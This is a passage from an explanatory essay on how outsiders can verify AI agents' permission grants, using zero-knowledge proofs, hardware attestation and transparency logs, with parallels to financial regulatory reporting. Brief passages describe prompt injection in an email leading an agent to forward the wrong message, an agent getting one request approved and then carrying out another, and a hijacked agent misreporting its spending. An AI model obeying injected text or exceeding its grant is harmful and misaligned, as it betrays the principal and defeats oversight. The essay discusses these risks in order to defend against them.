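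These speeds don't apply to Hasbini's design, because he rejects both of the faster proof systems. Gopalakrishna's relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use Groth16, which needs a setup ceremony in which several parties jointly create secret numbers and then destroy them. If they all kept their numbers and colluded, they could forge proofs. One honest participant is enough to prevent this, but a company would need another ceremony for every new or changed circuit.

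### Trusting a chip instead

The school could also send its encrypted grant to a checking program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The program compares the grant with the order and returns yes or no.

The dealer still needs evidence that the answer came from the right program. The hardware provides it by remote attestation. When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code. It later signs a statement containing this hash and a hash of the question and the answer. The dealer computes the hash of the published program and compares it with the code hash in the statement.

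*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used this method to show that an agent's answers had passed through a published safety filter, without revealing the agent's own code. The hardware took 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation, and a user could check it in 5 milliseconds. The agent and the filter ran 25 to 38 percent slower than on an ordinary machine, and the rented computer cost about 18 times as much per hour. Verification detected every change the researchers made to the filter, the attestation or the answer.

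With this method, the dealer has to trust whoever controls the hardware's signing keys. In Jin and colleagues' experiment that was Amazon, which ran the cloud service, and with Intel's version it would be Intel. The evidence also depends on how well the vendor has built the hardware, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out in a design for assessing funding applications. Someone who extracted a signing key could forge a yes for any order. Hasbini considers the main advantage of zero-knowledge proofs to be that the verifier doesn't have to trust a hardware vendor or a cloud operator.

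One advantage of hardware is that it can run almost any program, including a language model that interprets a limit such as "buy only a piano that suits a beginner". By contrast, proving in zero knowledge that a 13-billion-parameter model ran correctly takes about 15 minutes, according to Gopalakrishna. But an attestation shows only which program ran, not how well it works. The content filter that Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54 percent of unsafe examples, and they warn developers not to advertise an attestation as proof of safety.

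### A valid proof can rest on false facts

If the school board approves a ceiling of $700 and the bookkeeper commits to $7,000 by mistake, the agent can order a piano for $6,500 and produce a valid proof. The proof connects the order to the committed number, but nothing connects that number to the board's decision. Likewise, in the bank example, the triage agent can forward a merger plan that nobody has tagged as confidential and still prove that it followed the rule.

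Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce proofs. The best remedy in that design is to run the proving program beside the official records and have the record system sign the commitment. Another remedy is to combine a proof with an attestation that a particular program read the number from the records. Gopalakrishna has built this combination but tested it only with a software stand-in for the attestation hardware, and the stand-in provides no security of its own.

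*Analysis and Vulnerabilities in zkLogin* (Celi, Haddadi and Den Hartog, 2026) supports the concern. It studies the most widely used system for zero-knowledge authorization, which lets people approve blockchain transactions through an ordinary web login. The paper found that zkLogin's security depends on trustworthy login providers and on software that reads their tokens correctly, as well as on the proof itself, as Celi explains in *When ZKPs aren't enough and what it means for age verification policy*.

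A prompt injection in an email doesn't change the instructions that Alice approved, so their hash still matches. If the triage agent obeys the email and forwards the wrong message, the proof is still valid as long as the message has no confidential tag. The principal can also be unhappy with a valid purchase, such as a $640 piano that doesn't fit through the classroom door. A valid proof also isn't evidence that the limits were lawful.

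Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that an agent can get one request approved and then carry out another. The piano dealer is fairly safe because it can compare the proof with the order it receives. A gateway that approves a plan and can then no longer observe the agent needs further evidence, such as signed receipts from the services the agent used.

An agent can exceed its total budget even when one company handles every payment, because two simultaneous orders can both pass a check against the same balance. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, proposes reserving the money before authorizing a payment. A zero-knowledge version of the check would need the same reservation, with the remaining balance as another hidden input.

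### Turning instructions into equations

A circuit can only test limits that someone has written as equations. *The Aegis Protocol* (2025), an early proposal for proofs of this kind, shows how simple these limits are. An agent has a clearance between 1 and 4, a piece of data has a classification on the same scale, and the agent may log the data if its clearance minus the data's classification is at least 0.

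In Hasbini's design, the rule against forwarding confidential emails becomes a test that the "classification" field doesn't equal "confidential". The rule's English wording can accompany the test as an explanation but has no effect on the proof. The circuit can't express instructions that call for judgement. A company could leave such instructions out of its grants, but they may be the limits it cares about most.

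Language models can do part of the translation. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar, an open policy language from Amazon. Other components check each draft until it is good enough. This makes more instructions usable, but the Cedar rules must still be converted into a circuit, which can introduce further errors.

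It is hard to tell whether such a translation is right. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts one as correct if the code compiles, meets the style rules, and passes tests with requests it should allow and requests it should refuse. A rule can pass and still be wrong about a request that the tests don't cover. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that one earlier system's own checks caught only 9.2 percent of the errors its developers planted in correct rules. In the newer system, the model only fills in a template, which an ordinary program converts into rules. This prevents some errors in the code but doesn't help if the model misunderstands the sentence.

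Hiding the grant makes it harder to notice a mistake in translating the original instruction into a formal limit. A dealer who could read a $7,000 limit in a school's grant for a second-hand piano might ask whether it was right. If the limit is secret, only someone who can read both it and the original instruction can spot the mistake, so the school should check the formal version before it signs.

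### Finding a ceiling in ten tries

Each proof reveals very little, but the dealer can find the ceiling by asking for several. Suppose the dealer knows that the school's ceiling is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000 and can ask for a proof at any price. It starts at $501 and gets a valid proof. The agent can't produce one at $751 but can at $626, so the ceiling lies between $626 and $750. Each further question halves the range. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities, so the dealer needs at most ten questions to find the exact figure.

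Rate limits help only if they are very strict. *QuerySnout* (2022), a study of attacks that combine many permitted database queries, assumes that an attacker can make a few hundred queries before hitting a limit. That is far too many to protect a single ceiling, since even three answers narrow the range from 1,000 dollars to about 125. The limit must also apply to the grant as a whole, because otherwise three dealers with three questions each could share their answers.

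In Hasbini's design, a verifier normally learns only that some hidden condition failed, so a dealer can't tell from one refusal whether the price was too high or the deadline had passed. But the dealer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If an order for $626 succeeds and the same order for $751 fails a moment later, the price is almost certainly the cause. The time a check takes can also reveal which condition failed, so the Hasbini specification calls for checks that always take the same amount of time where security matters most.

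Making every proof part of a binding order works better. The dealer then can't test prices without risking a sale, because the first successful proof sells the piano at that price. The dealer could start at $1,000 and work down, but the agent can refuse a price that is within its ceiling. If it refuses in the same way when a price is above the ceiling, the dealer can't tell the two cases apart. The method doesn't suit an agent that buys from the same shop every week, since each purchase reveals another price that the ceiling allows.

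A proof can reveal the secret if the statement being proved is too narrow. Celi gives the example of a proof that someone's age is between 20 and 21, which nearly reveals the age. The traffic around the proofs can also reveal information. An observer who sees a sudden burst of checks against a trading limit can tell that a client is trading, even if every amount stays hidden. Gopalakrishna suggests sending dummy checks or grouping real ones to disguise the pattern, but hasn't tested either.

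## How can an outsider know that no grant is missing from the record?

Every check described so far starts with a grant that somebody has presented. The retailer that exported its customers' data might show an auditor a hundred signed, valid and sensible grants and withhold one that lets an agent send the same data to a broker. The auditor couldn't discover the missing grant by reading the others. The retailer could also let the agent act without a grant and write a backdated one after a customer complains. The signature wouldn't expose the false date, because the retailer controls both the signing key and the clock.

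A transparency log makes backdating very difficult. It also helps with omissions, but only in combination with evidence from outside the company.

### How a transparency log works

The most widely used design comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the standard also known as RFC 9162, note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Hasbini uses such a log for the hashes of grants. For the retailer it would work like this:

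1. The retailer sends the log's operator the commitment c to a new grant and keeps the text. The operator adds c to the end of the list and computes a leaf, H(0x00 ‖ c).
2. The operator combines the leaves in pairs, H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), as the school did with its list of piano dealers, until only one hash remains, called the root. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.
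3. The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. If anyone altered one commitment, every hash above it would change, including the root.
4. To prove that a grant is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which contains the hashes a checker needs to get from that leaf to the root. In a log of seven entries, the proof for the fourth has three hashes: the third leaf, the hash that covers the first two entries, and the hash that covers the last three.
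5. To prove that the log has only grown, the operator supplies a consistency proof between an old root and a new one. If the old root covered four entries and the new one covers seven, the hash of the last three is enough. The auditor combines it with the old root and should get the new root.

These proofs stay small because each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A million entries need about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof for a log that size therefore has about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and doubling the log adds one hash. A consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, in a log of 10,000 actions by AI agents.

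The order of the log's entries reveals backdating. If the root signed on Monday night covered 1,000,000 entries and the retailer's grant is number 1,000,412, the grant wasn't in the log when that root was signed, whatever date it contains.

### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, showing the broker one that contains the hundred and first grant and the auditor one that doesn't. Each tree would have a valid signed root and pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their auditing methods, so users have to treat a log as a trusted third party unless they can compare the roots they receive. The standard doesn't define a way to compare them.

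Newer designs give this job to witnesses, independent organisations that sign roots. Under the specification *tlog witness*, the operator sends each witness the new root with a consistency proof. Without needing to read any entries, the witness checks that the new log extends the last version it recorded, then adds its signature and the time. As *tlog cosignature* explains, users can require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses (a quorum) before they trust an inclusion proof.

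A larger quorum makes it harder for the operator to get two conflicting roots signed. If there are n witnesses and each root needs q signatures, two conflicting roots need 2q signatures in total. At least 2q − n witnesses must therefore sign both, which an honest witness never does. If the broker and the auditor each require four signatures from the same five witnesses, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses to deceive them. If they each require only two, the operator needs none, because it can show each root to a different pair of witnesses. It may also need none if the broker and the auditor rely on entirely different witnesses.

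### What the log can't catch

Even an honest log with honest witnesses commits the retailer only to the grants it has submitted. If the retailer never submits the broker's grant, the proofs for the other hundred grants remain valid, so checking them doesn't reveal the omission.

Systems that record agents' actions automatically have the same weakness. Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, records agents' actions on a user's own computer, but someone with full control of that computer can stop the program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. PunkGo doesn't yet compare its roots with anyone outside. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose a checking service that issues a signed receipt for every decision and stores it in an append-only ledger. They concede that their system doesn't cover agents that can reach a service without going through the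 checking service.

Hidden entries also let the retailer choose a grant after the agent has acted. On Monday the retailer could log ten grants for one agent, from very narrow to very broad, and later open whichever one fits what the agent did. All ten would be older than the action. To prevent this, the agent has to identify the log entry in its request, and the relying party has to keep that reference. The auditor can then demand that particular grant.

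### Evidence from outside the company

Relying parties can discourage omissions by refusing any request that comes without proof that its grant is in the log. An unlogged grant then won't work with any company that follows this rule. But a broker who wants the data badly enough may not ask for proof, and nobody outside the retailer can refuse an action that takes place entirely on the retailer's own systems.

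An auditor can also match the log against other companies' records. Each company that relies on a grant would keep a signed receipt with the number of the log entry, and the auditor would look up every receipt. A receipt without a matching entry points to a missing grant. Some entries may have no receipt only because the agent never used the grant. Financial regulators make a similar comparison when both sides of a trade file reports. But the auditor has to know which companies to ask, and a retailer that hides a grant will probably hide the broker's name too.

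Sampling can help find unknown counterparties if the auditor draws actions from a source the retailer doesn't control, such as its bank's payment records or its cloud provider's record of outgoing transfers. The auditor then asks for the logged grant for each action. As with the sample of exports, if 1 percent of actions have no grant, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one action without a grant. A sample of any size from the retailer's own list of grants would include none, because everything on that list has a grant.

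Grants can be missing from the record even if an auditor samples 300 actions and finds a logged grant for each one. That result lets the auditor say with about 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all actions lack a logged grant. If a company's agents take a million actions a year, almost 10,000 could still lack one. The auditor also has to separate the agents' actions from those of employees, which is difficult when services record an agent's request as if a person had made it.

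### A log that browsers enforce

Website certificates show that refusal can work on a very large scale. A certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. If an authority issues a bank's website certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency, first standardised in 2013 as RFC 6962, lets the bank monitor public logs for certificates it never requested.

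Browsers made logging compulsory in stages. Ayer recounts in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that in October 2015 Google caught Symantec, a large certificate authority, issuing unauthorised test certificates for google.com and 75 other domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Chrome now requires logging for all publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018, according to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*. If an authority leaves a certificate out of the logs, Chrome won't trust the website that uses it.

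A browser may accept a certificate before it appears in the log, because the log can first return a signed promise to publish it within a set time. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can inspect it, or two days if the limit is 24 hours. An agent with a company's bank account could do a lot of damage in that time, so a relying party would be safer insisting on an inclusion proof.

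Such a rule would be harder to enforce for agents. A few browser makers can impose a policy on the whole web, but agents use many kinds of services, and no company stands between agents and all of those services. Card networks may come closest, since they can refuse a payment, but they don't handle exports of customer data.

### The fight over hidden names

Certificate logs publish every website name in a certificate, including names that companies use only internally. Entrust's *Certificate Transparency Deployment in 2017* (2016) gives the example of payments.example.com, which reveals what the server is for. Ayer adds that a name can give away a new product or a takeover. Owners therefore asked for redaction, which would log payments.example.com as ?.example.com.

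People who monitored the logs objected that redaction left them unable to tell a harmless certificate from a dangerous one. In *Policy Discussion*, a public debate he opened for the Chrome team, Sleevi (2016) pointed out that ?.example.com might stand for a test server or for www.example.com, the main website. Outside researchers often notice suspicious certificates and warn the domain's owner, but a redacted name gives them too little information to do so. He also objected to relying on certificate authorities to redact only when the owner wanted it, since the logs exist to check those authorities. He preferred to forbid redaction unless the owner had published its consent in the domain's own records.

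Peter Bowen, another participant, argued that owners shouldn't have to publish more about their networks just to get security. The objection is reasonable because attackers do use published names. But hiding a name also affects people outside the company, including a later buyer of the domain who needs to know which certificates are still valid.

The engineers couldn't find a design that satisfied both sides. Messeri's *Name Redaction & RFC6962-bis* describes successive attempts with question marks, hashes and salted hashes, which left certificate authorities and browser makers unhappy. Stradling and Messeri's 2017 draft, *Certificate Transparency*, replaced each private part of a name with a hash of that part combined with a key identifier. Since the log also showed the identifier, anyone could test guesses at the private part. An eight-digit customer number would take at most 100 million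 guesses, which a computer can make in seconds. The weakness was partly deliberate, because it let owners check whether a hidden name was one of their own. A random salt that appeared only in the finished certificate would stop outsiders from guessing, but it would also stop an owner from checking a certificate that an attacker had obtained and kept.

The owner would then have to ask the certificate authority for the full name. Mozilla's *CA/CT Redaction* explains that if the person who obtained the certificate can veto the request, an attacker can use the veto to hide. Without a veto, someone might pose as the owner to uncover names that a company has good reason to keep private.

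In May 2016, Sleevi announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome wouldn't accept redacted entries until someone resolved these concerns. Symantec offered redaction anyway and set up a separate log for it. Chrome 53, released later that year, rejected a Chase Bank rewards site whose certificate Symantec had redacted. Ayer also found redacted certificates for Amazon, FedEx and Goldman Sachs websites that were probably public. This supports the watchers' fear that companies would hide names without needing to.

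The standards group moved redaction out of the main standard into a separate draft, which Stradling and Messeri let expire in July 2017. That autumn, Entrust, Comodo and other certificate authorities tried to revive the idea, partly for cameras and other connected devices. In *New RFC on CT Domain Label Redaction* (Sleevi, 2017), a mailing-list exchange about their plan, Eric Mill of the US General Services Administration replied that his agency and the Defense Department didn't need redaction, and that he thought it would reduce security. RFC 9162, published in 2021, has no redaction mechanism and only warns that logs can reveal private names. Owners who want to hide a name can use a wildcard certificate for *.example.com, which covers every name of that form, or run a private certificate authority that only their own devices trust.

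A log of hidden grants would conceal far more than redaction did. A redacted certificate still showed example.com, so the domain's owner knew there was something to ask about. A bare commitment identifies nobody, so if an attacker broke into the retailer's login system and issued a grant in its name, the retailer couldn't find that grant by searching the log. The log could show the principal's name beside each commitment, but then anyone could count the retailer's grants. Sleevi suggested another approach for certificates containing personal data, based on CONIKS, a Princeton design that lets people check their own entries without publishing everyone's names. A similar approach might work for permission grants, provided that relying parties refused any grant its principal couldn't look up.

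### Timing and volume

Suppose a log shows which company submitted each commitment. A law firm usually logs 40 grants a day, but one Sunday night it logs 600, and on Tuesday its client announces a takeover. A trader who watched the log would have known on Monday that something large was under way, without reading any of the grants. Mozilla likewise points out that redacting names doesn't help manufacturers hide how many devices they have shipped, because the number of certificates in the log stays the same.

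Lookups reveal information too. If a clinic requests proof of a patient's grant from the log, the log's operator learns that the clinic is dealing with the patient's agent. Laurie and colleagues raise this problem for browsers and prefer that the website send the proof itself. An agent could likewise attach the proof to its request.

The law firm could log dummy entries to hide which nights are busy. Each would be a commitment to the word "dummy", which the firm could open on request to show an auditor that the entry isn't a withheld grant.

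The firm could also keep its own tree of grants and send the public log only the root once an hour, however many grants it had issued. An agent's proof would then have two parts, one from its grant to the firm's root and one from that root to the public log. A new agent might have to wait up to an hour before anyone would accept its grant. The length of the first part of the proof would reveal roughly how many grants the firm had issued, unless the firm always padded its tree to the same size. Outsiders couldn't see that a particular grant existed, whereas a court's public docket shows them that a sealed filing exists. Only an auditor with the right to inspect the firm's tree could count its entries and ask for the ones the firm hadn't opened.

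## What does confidential reporting to financial regulators show?

A pension fund that wants to sell two million shares is in a similar position to the camera buyer with a ceiling. If other traders learn of the order, they will sell first, and the price will fall before the fund finishes selling. So the fund sells in small pieces, often through several brokers, none of whom knows the total. The law lets the fund hide its plan from the market, but somebody must report the trades to a regulator, which must keep them confidential. In many markets the regulator receives these reports every day, without anyone having to request them or file a complaint, and a firm that leaves out a trade breaks the law.

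### Reports that name the algorithm

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires an investment firm to report each trade, however small, to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. The original form has 65 fields, including the security, price, quantity, time, buyer and seller. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590 ANNEX I* (2017) lists the British fields. The first field marks a report as new or as a cancellation, so a firm that withdraws a report leaves a record of it.

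The report also identifies who made the investment decision inside the firm. If a computer algorithm made it, the firm has to give that algorithm a designation that is unique for each set of code or trading strategy, according to the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Another field identifies the person or algorithm responsible for carrying out the trade, which may be a different one. An investment decision algorithm determines which security to buy or sell, as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) explains, while an execution algorithm handles the order, for example by splitting it up. If "ALPHA7" decides to buy 50,000 Siemens shares and "SLICER2" buys them in 200 pieces, the reports name both.

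When several people make a decision together, the firm names the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set in advance. This is sensible, because a firm that could choose after a loss would be tempted to name a junior trader.

These fields are the closest existing parallel to reporting an AI agent's authority. A firm fills in the decision field only if it trades for itself or under a discretionary mandate, which is a client's standing permission to invest on the client's behalf. Such a mandate is effectively a permission grant, but the report doesn't include its terms. If a client has allowed only government bonds and ALPHA7 buys shares, the firm's report can be complete and accurate without showing the breach.

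Article 17 of the related directive, MiFID II, lets the regulator require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies and the parameters or limits that apply to its systems. The regulator receives the facts of every trade but asks for the limits only when it has a reason to look. Agents' grants could work similarly. A daily report would contain the agent's identifier, the action and a commitment to the grant, and the regulator would ask for the text behind the commitment when an action looked wrong.

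The firm assigns the designations itself, so a regulator who reads "ALPHA7" can see that the same program was behind a series of trades, but not what the program does. Designations would be even less informative for an agent built on a language model, because a new instruction or a new version of the model can change its behaviour while the surrounding code stays the same. A rule for agents would have to specify which changes require a new designation.

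### A number for every large trader

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires more of large traders than of others. Rule 13h-1, as published (SEC, 2012), defines a large trader as anyone whose trades in listed shares and options reach two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Purchases and sales both count, so a fund that buys shares for $12 million and sells others for $9 million on the same day has traded $21 million and qualifies.

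The trader must then file a form with the SEC "promptly", which normally means within ten days, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Rule 13h-1*. It files again within 45 days of the end of each year, and after any quarter in which its details have become inaccurate. It receives an eight-digit number and must give all its brokers that number and a list of the accounts it covers. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017) adds that a trader may attach a four-digit suffix for each of its units. A company could number its agents in the same way, letting a regulator follow one agent or all of them.

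Brokers keep the details of the trades. For every transaction in a large trader's account, the broker records the trader's number, the security, the price, the quantity, the exchange and the time, among other things. The records must be ready the morning after the trade, and the SEC can demand them by the opening of business on the day after its request, or on the same day in unusual circumstances. Federal law protects the information from freedom-of-information requests, but not from Congress or other federal agencies.

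The rule depends on traders counting their own trades honestly. Brokers have to watch for large traders who haven't registered, but each broker need only consider the trades that pass through it. If a trader buys $12 million of shares through each of two brokers on the same day, the $24 million total is well above the threshold, but neither broker has reason to suspect a large trader. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, calls this monitoring ineffective for this reason, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The group suggests that the SEC look for such traders itself, in a database that covers all brokers.

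### Following an order from firm to firm

That database is the Consolidated Audit Trail. Before it existed, regulators investigated suspicious trading with questionnaires called "blue sheets". An electronic version has been in use since the late 1980s, but it covers only completed trades. It therefore misses spoofing, in which a trader places large orders to move the price and cancels them before anyone can accept. A record of what agents have done would have the same gap if it left out requests that a service refused or the agent withdrew.

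The SEC ordered the exchanges to build the audit trail in 2012, and the exchanges reported that it was fully in operation in July 2024. Exchanges and brokers report every order in US shares and listed options, and each change, cancellation, hand-over and execution, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and the operator links these identifiers into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain". If the pension fund's broker passes part of an order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange, a regulator can follow the shares through all three. Delegation chains between AI agents also cross from company to company, but nobody has a duty to link those records.

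A regulator also needs to recognise the same customer at different brokers. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes how the audit trail does this. The broker converts the customer's social security number into an interim code and sends only the code. A separate part of the system then converts it into a customer ID, which the broker never learns. Since the same social security number always leads to the same ID, the regulator can add up the customer's trades at every broker without knowing who the customer is.

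The Financial Information Forum objected that an attacker could reverse the interim codes. There are only a billion possible social security numbers, so anyone who stole the codes could use an ordinary computer to run every number through the same hash function and find matches in minutes. A fresh random salt for each report would prevent this, as it does in a permission grant, but the two brokers' codes would no longer match. The group asked for the system to delete the codes once it had assigned an ID. The exchanges replied that the system would then give the customer a new ID with every report. They keep the codes in an isolated database that a few approved staff can enter temporarily to fix operational problems, and the SEC accepted this.

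Anyone who wants to total an agent's spending at several companies will face the same choice, because an identifier that lets a supervisor add up the payments also lets the companies compare their records. A random grant number would at least be impossible to guess, unlike a social security number.

### Why the SEC removed the names

The audit trail was supposed to contain customers' names and addresses. In 2020 the SEC exempted social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth from reporting. In February 2025 it also exempted the names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers. In January 2026 it made both exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and approved deleting the personal data already in the system.

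The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) gives two main reasons. The first is that criminals had become more sophisticated, and one who knew a customer's name, address and recent trades might impersonate that customer to a broker. The second is that regulators could still trace a customer ID to its accounts and get the name from the brokers who opened them. The SEC admitted that this would slow investigations. A regulator who could once find a name with a single query now has to contact the broker and wait for a reply, which usually takes ten business days for blue sheets.

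This is a reasonable compromise for a regulator investigating last month's trades, and it would suit many permission grants. An outside checker could look for suspicious patterns in records without names, then ask the company for the names in the few cases that matter. It works for trades because brokers have to know who their customers are and keep the records. With agents, an investigator might be able to trace a grant only to a software client that registered itself.

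Privacy objections remain. The American Securities Association's *ASA Welcomes SEC’s CAT PII Exemption* praised the 2025 decision as a step against "warrantless government surveillance". SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, objected that once a regulator has learned who is behind a customer ID, it can follow all of that person's trading from then on, even if it asked for the name because of a single trade. The SEC replied that rules on security, access and logging are reasonably designed to prevent any use of the IDs for non-regulatory purposes. That reply addresses misuse, but SIFMA's objection also covers an official who has a proper reason to look and sees far more than the reason requires. Giving customers a new ID every year would limit this, but it would also make regulators lose track of schemes that last longer.

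### What it costs to record everything

When the SEC approved the audit trail in 2016, it expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million, and their budget for 2026, after several rounds of savings, is about $156 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the costs had "ballooned beyond belief" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Costs rose partly because the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan had allowed for roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, according to the SEC.

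The industry also criticizes how the exchanges run the system. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA complains of insular decisions and asks the SEC to pay for the audit trail from its own budget. Still, even those who want a cheaper system see a strong case for keeping one in some form. FINRA (2026), American brokers' self-regulatory body, argues that a consolidated audit trail supports market integrity and investor confidence.

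On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the audit trail. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a company it appoints, and Congress would fund it. Randall puts the expected saving at more than $100 million a year. He also quotes Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, who welcomed the plan and said the system had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A government database would be an attractive target even without names. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Until it adopts a final rule, the exchanges will continue to run the audit trail.

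The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time and save the evidence for three years. Without this rule, nobody could tell which of two firms acted first. Anyone who pieces together a delegation chain from several companies' logs needs a similar rule, especially if a revocation and a purchase happened within the same second.

Regulators have also cut the system's costs by recording less. In 2026, for example, the SEC removed the large traders' numbers from the audit trail. A few weeks later, it asked in its concept release whether it could still find unregistered large traders without them. It could add up the trades under each customer ID, but the audit trail would no longer show whether that customer had registered.

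### Archegos and the missing total

The collapse of Archegos Capital Management in March 2021 shows what can happen when nobody adds up an investor's positions. Archegos invested Bill Hwang's personal fortune, mostly through total return swaps. In these contracts, a bank pays the investor when a share's price rises, and the investor pays the bank when the price falls. The investor also pays a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so the records show the bank as the owner, although the investor gains and loses as if it owned them.

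In its lawsuit, the SEC put Archegos's total exposure at $10 billion in March 2020 and $160 billion at its peak a year later. Much of the exposure was to a handful of companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS and the Chinese tutoring company GSX Techedu. Each bank knew about its own swaps with Archegos. If ten banks had each accepted a $16 billion position, the total would have been $160 billion, but no bank would have seen anything alarming in its own books.

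The banks asked about the rest, but Archegos's staff misled them about how large and concentrated the portfolio was. In 2024 a jury convicted Hwang and his finance chief of fraud. The banks had relied on the customer to report its own total, which is as unsafe as trusting a hijacked shopping agent to report how much of its budget it has spent.

On 22 March 2021 ViacomCBS announced that it would sell new shares, and within four days its share price had fallen by about half. The banks demanded more collateral than Archegos could provide. On 25 March Archegos told them on a joint call that it had about $120 billion of positions left and only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money, according to the investigation that Credit Suisse commissioned. By then it was a race to sell. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little or nothing, while slower banks lost more than $10 billion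 between them:

| Bank | Loss |
|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | $5.5 billion |
| Nomura | About $2.9 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $911 million |
| UBS | $861 million |
| MUFG | About $300 million |

American regulators had plenty of data, but very little of it could be traced to Archegos. As a family office, a firm that manages one family's money, Archegos didn't have to register as an investment adviser. Investment managers with at least $100 million in listed shares must report their holdings every quarter, but swaps don't count. The large-trader rule and the audit trail didn't cover swaps either. They did cover the shares that the banks bought to protect themselves, so the SEC could see large purchases by several banks but not the single customer behind them.

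European regulators were somewhat better placed, because EU law already required banks to report their derivatives, including swaps. The EU's markets authority later used these reports to reconstruct how Archegos had built up its positions. Some of the warning signs were therefore in a regulator's database before the collapse, which suggests that collecting reports does little good unless somebody has the job of adding them up in time.

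The SEC's own swap reporting began on 8 November 2021, under rules it had prepared long before Archegos failed. Dealers must report swaps on single shares to a central repository, generally within 24 hours, and identify each party by a code. The SEC can now search many banks' reports for one customer's code. Since February 2022 the public has been able to see the price and size of individual swaps, but not the parties' names.

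In December 2021 the SEC proposed going further by requiring anyone with a very large swap position to disclose it publicly, under their own name, by the next business day. For swaps on shares, the threshold would have been $300 million or, if lower, 5 percent of the company's shares. Investors objected that rivals would copy their trades or bet against them, the same worry that leads a buyer to hide a ceiling. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Confidential reporting continued, probably because it doesn't give competitors anything to use.

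For agents, this suggests that limits that apply across many relying parties need a shared identifier and someone who receives every party's figures. The reports also have to cover every way of reaching the same result, since a total that counted Archegos's shares but not its swaps would have been nearly useless.

An agent's budget is in one respect easier to supervise than Archegos was, because it sets a limit. No law limited how large Archegos could become, so a regulator who saw the $160 billion would still have had to judge whether it was too much. In AP2's example the budget is $1,000, and a program could compare the agent's total spending with that limit after every payment. The program could even run on data that its operator can't read. But it would have to work in seconds, because a report that arrives the next morning is too late to stop the spending.

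Financial markets haven't fully solved that problem either. American brokers must check orders against preset financial limits before the orders reach an exchange, but each broker sets these limits for its own customers and checks only the orders it handles. Checks that cover the whole market come too late to stop an order from reaching an exchange.

### Weekly totals for the public

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets in the United States, publishes some of the information it receives in confidence. Every day, brokers and clearing firms report to it the positions of each customer whose holdings are above a certain size. For crude oil, the threshold is 350 contracts, or 350,000 barrels. The Commodity Exchange Act forbids the CFTC to publish anything that would reveal an individual trader's position, with narrow exceptions.

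The CFTC normally publishes its *Commitments of Traders* report on Fridays, with the totals for the previous Tuesday. The report shows how many contracts are held by each category of trader, such as companies that produce or use the commodity and funds that invest other people's money. It also gives the share of the market held by the four and the eight largest traders. It doesn't name any of them, so a baker can find out whether speculators have bought heavily into wheat but not who those speculators are.

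A total can still expose individual traders if it covers too few of them. Suppose only two funds hold wheat contracts, and the published total is 9,000. A fund that holds 4,000 can subtract its own position and learn that its rival holds 5,000. The CFTC therefore publishes the report only for markets where at least 20 traders are above the reporting threshold. The three-day delay also makes the figures less useful to anyone who wants to trade against a particular fund.

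A regulator could publish similar figures about agents, such as the share of a bank's savings that agents would move if a rival raised its interest rate slightly. Depositors would benefit from knowing this, and no customer's grant would have to become public.

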